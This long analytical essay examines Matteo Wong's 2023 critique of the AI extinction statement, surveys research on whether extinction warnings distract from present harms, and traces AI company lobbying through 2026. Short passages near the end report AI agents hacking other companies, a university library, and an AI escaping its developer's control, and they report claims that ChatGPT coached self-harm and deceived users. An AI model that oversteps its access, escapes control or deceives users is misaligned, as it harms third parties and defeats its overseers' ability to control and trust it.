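# Matteo Wong's "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" and the dispute over the 2023 AI extinction statement

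## The extinction statement and Wong's case against it

*The Atlantic* published the journalist Matteo Wong's article "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" on 2 June 2023. The text also circulated that year as *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. Wong was answering a one-sentence warning about human extinction from artificial intelligence, which the heads of several leading AI companies had signed three days earlier along with hundreds of researchers and public figures. He argued that the warning served those companies' interests and that the harm AI was already doing to people needed attention first.

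In this dispute, "existential risk" means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. "Present harms" means the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, copyright infringement and labour abuses.

### The statement and where it came from

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, usually known as the extinction statement, on 30 May 2023. The 22-word statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

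In a short preamble, CAIS wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was an attempt to overcome this and open up discussion. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. The preamble mentions a broad spectrum of other "important and urgent risks", but the statement itself contains no policy, timescale or account of how AI might kill everyone. CAIS left these out deliberately because its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite people who disagreed about the details. He told the *New York Times* that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

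More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader from Meta had. Most of the signatories were not executives, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, counted more than 100 professors of AI among them.

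Meyer (2023) observed in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were also missing from the signatories. Both had signed an open letter in March that called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed that letter. The one-sentence May statement contained no specific demands of them. Meyer thought this lack of detail was probably a large part of the attraction for Altman and others, since the statement promoted the power of the technology without limiting what the companies could do next.

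The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge. The AI companies did not write it; if they had, that would strongly support Wong's reading. In February 2026 Krueger told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that he had "initiated" the statement. For most of his career, he said, researchers had treated extinction as a taboo subject and feared for their jobs if they raised it. This is his own account, given nearly three years later, but it fits both his writing and the press reports from the time. A month before the statement appeared, Krueger (2023) asked in *Facing AI extinction* why so many AI researchers dismissed the danger. On the day of publication, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that CAIS had organised the statement, and described Krueger as an academic who "helped push for" it. According to Roose,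 the text went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and only then to the AI companies, where some employees signed.

Academics and a nonprofit started the warning and the industry joined later, so the crudest version of the charge, that the companies invented it, is wrong. The companies may still have gained from it, and signing the statement required very little of their executives.

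### Altman in Washington and London

Wong read the statement in light of the previous few weeks, when Altman and other executives had been asking governments for regulation. On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he called government intervention "critical" as models become more powerful, and suggested licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a new agency should issue the licences, Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that" and agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away. The industry was not united behind the idea. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, disagreed with it, and IBM wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI.

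Extinction hardly came up at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and the third witness, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. Wong calls the testimony a "toned-down version" of the extinction statement, and the transcript supports that description. But this is slightly awkward for his argument, because if talk of extinction is good advertising, Altman didn't use it even when a senator raised the subject in front of a national audience.

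Eight days later, Altman was in London discussing the European Union's draft AI Act, which might have put systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in a "high risk" category with extra safety requirements. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He added that the company would try, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

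Wong's summary of the episode is shorter and harsher. He reports Altman's statement that OpenAI could leave if the rules were too stringent, but omits the promise to try to comply. Still, Wong was right that Altman welcomed a hypothetical American agency and, within days, objected to a European law that was nearly in place. DW also quotes Altman as saying that the current draft "would be overregulating". A company might object to a badly drafted law whether it sincerely feared its own technology or merely wanted to look responsible, so the remark is weak evidence of motive.

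### The distraction claim

Wong makes three claims that can be judged separately. The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources away from present harms. The word "decoy" expresses this claim in the headline but does not appear in the body of the article, where most of the direct support comes from people Wong interviewed. Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow who studied algorithmic bias, told him that the "sci-fi narrative" in the statement "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called it a "ghost story" that people were using to "hijack attention" from the problems regulation ought to solve.

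In his own voice, Wong mostly describes harms he thinks are being neglected, including facial recognition that fails along racial lines and misgenders people, biased medical diagnoses, sexist recruiting software, financial scams and nonconsensual pornography. He suggests that algorithmic harms may be neglected because they fall mainly on marginalised people and are therefore easier to ignore, whereas the collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too. Raji makes a related point about status, saying that people listen to Altman even though his account is far removed from how the harms actually happen.

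This mechanism is plausible, and the present harms are not in doubt, but the article gives no evidence that attention to them had fallen or would have been higher without the warning. Wong's contrast between everyday harms and "a future AI cataclysm only its architects are warning about" is also misleading. Many of the professors who signed worked for no AI company, and neither did McKibben, a climate writer who also signed. He told Meyer that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings, he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. Hendrycks rejected the trade-off, telling O'Brien that society could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting to address the catastrophes that might follow.

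### The industry-interest claim

Wong argues more confidently, and in his own voice, that extinction warnings serve AI companies as advertising and as a way to shape regulation. On advertising, he cites Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who said that the warning makes the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Wong takes this as a message to investors that they would be fools to stay out of a technology on the scale of fire or nuclear fission. He adds that a warning protects a company from blame, because the company can later say that it begged for regulation. He compares this with the crisis communications of tobacco companies, oil companies and Facebook. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against mass surveillance, called such a warning "really sophisticated PR" from a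 company going full speed ahead with the technology.

The worry about regulation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator or the regulator's rules. Whittaker described the calls for a new agency as "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", since the companies would shape the agency and weaken it. She had discussed such an agency with others in 2015 and thought the idea was "warmed-up leftovers". Raji thought it would take decades to get close to having one. Safiya Noble, who studies the internet at UCLA, said the rules the companies talked about favoured their own interests. As precedents, Wong cites Mark Zuckerberg, who told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation", and Sam Bankman-Fried, who asked Congress for clear rules on cryptocurrency in early 2022, months before his arrest for fraud. Wong also notes that the AI companies spent many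 millions of dollars lobbying Congress in the first quarter of 2023.

These precedents show that companies can easily ask for regulation and sometimes do so insincerely. They cannot show that this request was insincere, because an honest executive would make the same one. The useful test is how the companies responded when legislators proposed specific rules. The article also tends to conflate motive with effect. Wong acknowledges that Altman had written about the danger before he co-founded OpenAI, which makes it harder to believe that he adopted the fear to sell ChatGPT. But a sincere warning could still attract investment.

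### The science-fiction claim

Wong's third claim, and the one he makes most fully as his own, is that nothing on offer from companies like Microsoft and Google in 2023 gave reason to expect the end of civilisation. He writes that the AI apocalypse "remains science fiction" and that GPT-4 had improved on earlier programs "only incrementally". In his last paragraph, he calls the statement "a tweet, not scripture; a matter of faith, not evidence". Whittaker gave the technical reason, saying that the newer systems had more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but that there had been no "fundamental step changes" in how they worked. Many of Wong's other interviewees doubted that AI would get much beyond its current abilities.

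Much of this misses what the signatories were saying. Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was claiming that GPT-4 or ChatGPT, as they then stood, posed this kind of danger, and the press release refers to a threat from "future AIs". Bengio was closer to the position that Wong attacks, since he told Wong that the technology was already capable enough to risk a world-ending catastrophe. Most of the other signatories disagreed with the critics about the rate of progress. If larger models of the same kind would keep gaining abilities, the lack of a new design was little reassurance. Whittaker's remark assumes that they would not, and the article offers no evidence for that beyond the doubts of the people quoted. Wong later gave the other side more credit. In August 2025, the subheading of his article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong 2025) described the industry's apocalyptic voices as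 "harder to dismiss".

### Remedies and replies

Wong prefers policies that address present harms. Companies could publicly document their training data and model design. Courts or regulators could hold them liable when their products generate libel or medical misinformation. Legislators could pass antitrust laws, and governments could enforce existing laws on civil rights, intellectual property and consumer protection. Cahn gives the example of a shop that systematically targets Black customers. Civil-rights law forbids this when people make the decision, and he sees no difference when an algorithm makes it.

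Wong presents these measures as the realistic alternative to a new agency, but they do not exclude one. At the Senate hearing, Marcus asked for transparency about training data as well as a safety review before release and an agency that could recall products. Altman agreed, at least in general terms, that companies should bear clear responsibility for harm and that independent auditors should examine their models. The main disagreement with the industry critics Wong cites is over what should come first and who should write the rules.

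The article gives some space to the other side. Wong concedes that at least some signatories "do seem to earnestly believe" in the danger, and he quotes Bengio: "If it's an existential risk, we may have one chance, and that's it". Hendrycks told him that the signatures of company leaders could be a sign of genuine concern. He also criticized the companies, saying that the public needed to end an "arms race" in which they put development ahead of safety. Bender responded to the suggestion that the leaders were sincere by asking, "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" OpenAI's spokesperson replied by email that its mission required work on "both current and longer-term risks" and that the company was collaborating with policymakers and researchers.

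Interviews like these are good evidence of what experienced critics believed and why. Whittaker, Raji and Noble had worked on the subject for years, and their testimony supports one of Wong's better points, that concrete proposals existed long before ChatGPT made executives interested in regulation. But Wong's five critics had no special access to Altman's motives, and a researcher can know a great deal about biased software without knowing how fast models will improve. Finding out whether newspapers and legislators were neglecting discrimination because they were busy with extinction requires data on their attention, which interviews cannot provide.

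### Similar criticism in 2023

Other writers made overlapping arguments that spring and summer. Before the statement appeared, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in *No need to wait for the future* that focusing on imagined long-term risks did a disservice to people whom AI was already affecting. On the day the statement was published, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful case than Wong's in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They allowed that AI might one day wipe out humanity but denied that this was urgent, and they thought that people misusing AI would become dangerous well before a rogue system did. They wrote that the executives should shut down their data centres if they really believed the danger was close.

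Nature's 29 June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that doomsday talk encouraged investment, weakened the case for regulation and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Wong had a somewhat different worry, that the companies were inviting regulation in order to control it. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the journal in July in *Nature and the Machines*, counting it among the critics who wanted to set aside the question of existential risk or put it off to the distant future. Morozov (2023), in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, left open whether machines might rebel. He objected to the project of building AI that is generally smarter than humans, which he expected to make public institutions dependent on companies that have to turn a profit, even if the machines were perfectly safe.

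## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Wong and the critics he interviewed offered no data for their claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Since then, philosophers have examined the argument behind it, researchers have tested it in surveys, and others have looked for signs of distraction in search traffic, grants and government policy. Most of what they found counts against the claim, but the evidence about public opinion is much better than the evidence about legislators and funders.

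### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and blog posts, including Nature's editorial. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
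- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist later.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has all these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they already had power and resources. Swoboda and colleagues also note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products, which makes Wong's comparison with tobacco companies seem less apt.

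Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies prefer to talk about the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but they grant that some distraction is possible because priorities can conflict. For example, someone whose main concern is extinction might see removing bias from training data as ineffective.

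Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument carefully, and some of its steps are weak. Pichai's reaction to an embarrassing product is little evidence of what Google's lobbyists discuss with legislators. Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill only after California's legislature had spent time passing it, and critics say concern about existential risk takes up legislators' time, among other things. The ChatGPT explanation for investment is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

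The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest version of the claim. Raji and Whittaker told Wong that extinction stories take attention directly, which requires none of the four effects. A journalist with time for one AI story may choose extinction over a biased recruiting tool, whatever is happening to investment. Swoboda and colleagues also set out to test the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, without specifying how much. Since they allow for some distraction, they are rejecting the stronger claim that the distraction is significant.

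### A fixed or growing pool of attention

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) is mainly about direct competition for attention. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, writes that his heart is mostly with AI safety, the field concerned with existential risk, rather than AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. He cites Wong's article as an example of "conspiracy theories" in which people raise fears about AI expressly to distract from the real issues. That description fits Wong's headline better than his article, which concedes that some of the signatories were sincere.

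Häggström points out that more attention for one field can hurt or help a neighbouring field, depending on whether the two compete for a fixed amount of attention or interest in one increases the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 20 on existential risk and 80 on present harms, and a widely publicised warning raises the time spent on existential risk to 50 hours. Present harms then get only 50 hours if the total stays at 100, but more than 80 if the total rises above 130.

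| | Existential risk | Present harms | Total | Present harms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20 hours | 80 hours | 100 hours | 80% |
| Fixed pool | 50 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
| Pool grows a little | 50 hours | 70 hours | 120 hours | 58% |
| Pool grows a lot | 50 hours | 110 hours | 160 hours | 69% |

If the total time legislators spend on AI is fixed, the extra 30 hours for extinction risk come out of the time for present harms. If the warning persuades legislators to spend more time on AI overall, present harms can gain too, but only if the total grows by more than 30 hours. In the last row, present harms get 30 more hours than before but a smaller share of the total, so the warning counts as a distraction only if attention is measured by share.

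Before-and-after figures also can't identify the cause. If ChatGPT's popularity alone would have raised the time a legislature spends on present harms to 130 hours, but it ends up spending 110, then the warning reduced that time by 20 hours, even though the total rose.

Häggström considers the direction of the effect an empirical question, which the studies available in 2024 had not settled. He thinks it may matter even more whether existential risk is real. If it is the "ghost story" that Whittaker described, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if it is real, efforts to silence discussion of it are misguided.

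The risk can deserve attention even if it is unlikely. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. He wants regulators to address short-term and long-term risks together. His argument is a good reason to give existential risk some attention, but it doesn't determine how much time a legislature should spend on it. Even if the risk is real, addressing it may still take attention away from present harms, though that could be worthwhile.

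Häggström also says that the demands for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics. He quotes Hinton, who considers AI replacing humanity a more serious threat than discrimination but says discrimination needs "to be confronted urgently". Häggström may be right about the imbalance, but people worried about extinction were getting the headlines in 2023 and had less reason to complain.

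### What headlines do to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. The first experiment, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 people each from the US and the UK, and the third, in June, recruited 4,800 Americans.

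Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about existential threats from AI. A second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Across the studies, participants judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

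The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the same ratings for immediate risks, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction. Respondents consistently rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate ones.

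The exception was in the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted their P values. (A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.) The adjusted value here was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. It would be silly to dismiss the result for missing the cut-off by 0.001, especially as this kind of drop would be expected if extinction warnings distract from present harms.

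A better reason to doubt the drop in the second study is that the third study, which was larger, didn't find one. Its estimate was an increase of 0.11 points, with an adjusted P value of 0.67. However, the third study had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement rather than one from each category, so it wasn't an exact repeat. The drop was probably either chance or a small effect that depends on the setting. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi call the effects on immediate harms "mixed" and conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

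Häggström also cites a much smaller 2023 experiment by Friedrich, who surveyed 82 students for a four-week course project. Those who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about AI bias, and they were more supportive of policies against it (β = 0.23). Students who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. The sample is too small to add more than a little evidence, but the results agree with the larger studies.

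Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the 2023 articles criticising the extinction statement, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the worry about individual opinions from the worry about the coalitions of advocates that influence policy, and thought neither had come true.

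The experiments address only distraction among individuals. A participant can rate extinction, bias and job losses all as serious, but a legislator has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Years of lobbying, or a government's decision to hire specialists in one kind of risk, may also have quite different effects from reading five headlines. In their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction at the individual level, but consider the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention still open. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

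### Attention and money in 2023

Häggström, like Swoboda and colleagues, relies on Grunewald's December 2023 analysis of institutional and public attention, so their agreement on this point isn't independent confirmation. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people who focus on existential risk. He looked for signs that present harms were getting less attention after the spring of 2023, when GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement put existential risk in the news.

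The most detailed part of Grunewald's analysis uses Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. A standard deviation measures how much a series usually varies. For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

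These estimates are weak evidence, as he acknowledged. They assume that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. The copyright figure fits the distraction claim, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Some of the apparent gains are also ambiguous. The largest, 0.4 standard deviations, was for Emily Bender, one of the critics Wong quoted. People who looked her up may have been following the argument about extinction rather than reading about biased software.

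The grants are more concrete evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That month it also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would put more than $200 million into work on present harms. Grants can take many months to arrange, so some of these may have been in progress before the extinction statement. The grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding for this work, but not a slower shift away from it.

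Grunewald took one example for each side from government policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction claim better. Of its four roundtables about risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

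At this summit, at least, existential risk received most of the attention. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Grunewald found this reasonable, since an international meeting suits discussion of global dangers. But a summit also brings a subject ministers' time and press coverage, which discrimination does not get from an assurance that someone else is dealing with it.

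### State action up to 2026

American officials took up several present harms with some energy in the years after the statement, when the neglect that critics feared should have become easier to see. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* lists some of this activity. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, and in October a senator introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In January 2026, 35 state attorneys general demanded that Elon Musk's xAI do more to stop people from making nonconsensual sexual images with its chatbot Grok. Wong had listed nonconsensual pornography among the neglected harms.

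Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

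The same suits also cover much larger dangers. Several refer to AI agents that hacked into other companies, and Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its alignment with human values can be shown, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In these cases, officials are using the same laws and lawyers to pursue both kinds of risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to one must reduce attention to the other.

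The suits do not show that the extinction statement helped. The states had spent years on similar cases against social media companies, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers. The states could have extended that campaign to chatbots even if no one had mentioned extinction. The larger dangers appear in the suits partly because an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company in July. The suits also do not cover everything on Wong's list. The allegations in the news reports concern children, medical advice, violence and deception, rather than biased software. Politicians have long found harm to children an easier cause to adopt, and Wong's suggestion that harms to marginalised people are easier to ignore could still be right.

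A lawsuit from November shows how difficult it is to tell whether extinction warnings divert attention from present harms or increase the total attention paid to AI's dangers. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses under California's unfair competition law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups and reports that they want to halt further development, citing "catastrophic" risks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape, then describes other incidents, including an AI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library.

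Critics expected extinction warnings to push aside organisations like these, which are now giving a similar warning themselves. The groups may have decided that catastrophic risk belongs with the harms they already worked on, and the case may bring them new donors and staff. But if their budgets stay the same, the lawyers working on the case have less time for ordinary consumer complaints.

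## What the AI companies did about regulation

Wong's industry-interest claim holds that extinction warnings are mainly a way to shape regulation. If so, one would expect executives to call for rules in public while their lobbyists resist binding ones in private. One would also expect any rules they do support to fall mostly on rivals or apply to systems that are still far off. It would count against the claim if a company backed a binding rule that would soon cost it money, or gave up time or revenue without being legally required to. The other half of the claim, that the warnings serve as advertising, is harder to test because a company that really was careful would also want its customers to know.

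### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published less than three weeks after Wong's article, describes documents that *TIME* obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The documents cover OpenAI's dealings with EU officials from June 2022, when three of its staff went to Brussels. They were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", with strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September 2022 OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system".

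In the white paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its output could pass for authentic human work. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and for permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new assessment. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to move the heaviest duties from the makers of general-purpose systems to the companies that put them to risky uses.

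OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it no longer included the amendment on authentic-looking output. Instead, it gave makers of "foundation models" (powerful systems trained on large amounts of data) a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. Two much larger companies wanted similar changes, so the documents can't show how much OpenAI's white paper mattered.

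This private resistance is what we would expect if the industry-interest claim were true, but the timing makes it slightly weaker evidence. OpenAI sent the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the extinction statement. Someone can consistently fear a future superintelligence and think that GPT-3 is safe for drafting job descriptions. That fear is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's objection to strict rules for general-purpose systems as a class, because any superintelligence would presumably belong to that class.

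### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener aimed at catastrophic risk. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the model down. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of CAIS, was one of the bill's official sponsors.

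OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, although OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including an end to the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had happened, and got many of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without quite endorsing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply.

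Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models could be just as dangerous.

For OpenAI and Google, this episode supports Wong better than the European documents do, because the bill addressed the same danger their leaders had warned about. Kwon's preference for federal law was respectable, but Congress was not close to passing any. The episode also makes it very hard to treat CAIS as a front for the industry, because its affiliate spent the year promoting a law that two of the signatories' companies wanted to stop.

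### State laws, pre-emption and political money

In 2025 Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it that September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies satisfy the state's rules by complying with federal or European ones. Anthropic's support counts only modestly against the industry-interest claim, because the company already published such a framework and the law mostly obliged its competitors to do the same.

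The larger dispute was about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI asked the White House for it in March 2025. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, with no federal rules to replace state rules. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* in June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Political donations were divided in the same way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not quite OpenAI's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.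 The companies are unlikely to be using fear of extinction for one shared regulatory purpose if they are paying for opposite sides of the same elections, though each could still be pursuing its own advantage.

### The call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not by themselves slow development.

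Several rivals agreed. Altman promised evaluators the same access and said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should make its own technology safe, and that liability for harm already gave it a reason to. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted no new laws. Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the idea of evaluators but objected to leaving control to "a handful of entities".

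Nadella's objection resembles the one Whittaker made in 2023 to a new agency, and some of the proposals are open to it. Hassabis wanted a standards body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers, probably paid for by the industry. Musk suggested that competitors review each other's models, since officials would struggle to judge them. Both had a practical reason, since the companies have most of the expertise and computers, but that would also leave a regulator dependent on the firms it regulates.

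On 29 September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown. He had little to object to, because the accord let each company set its own pace.

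### Anthropic's draft bill

In October *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay the evaluators who inspected them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

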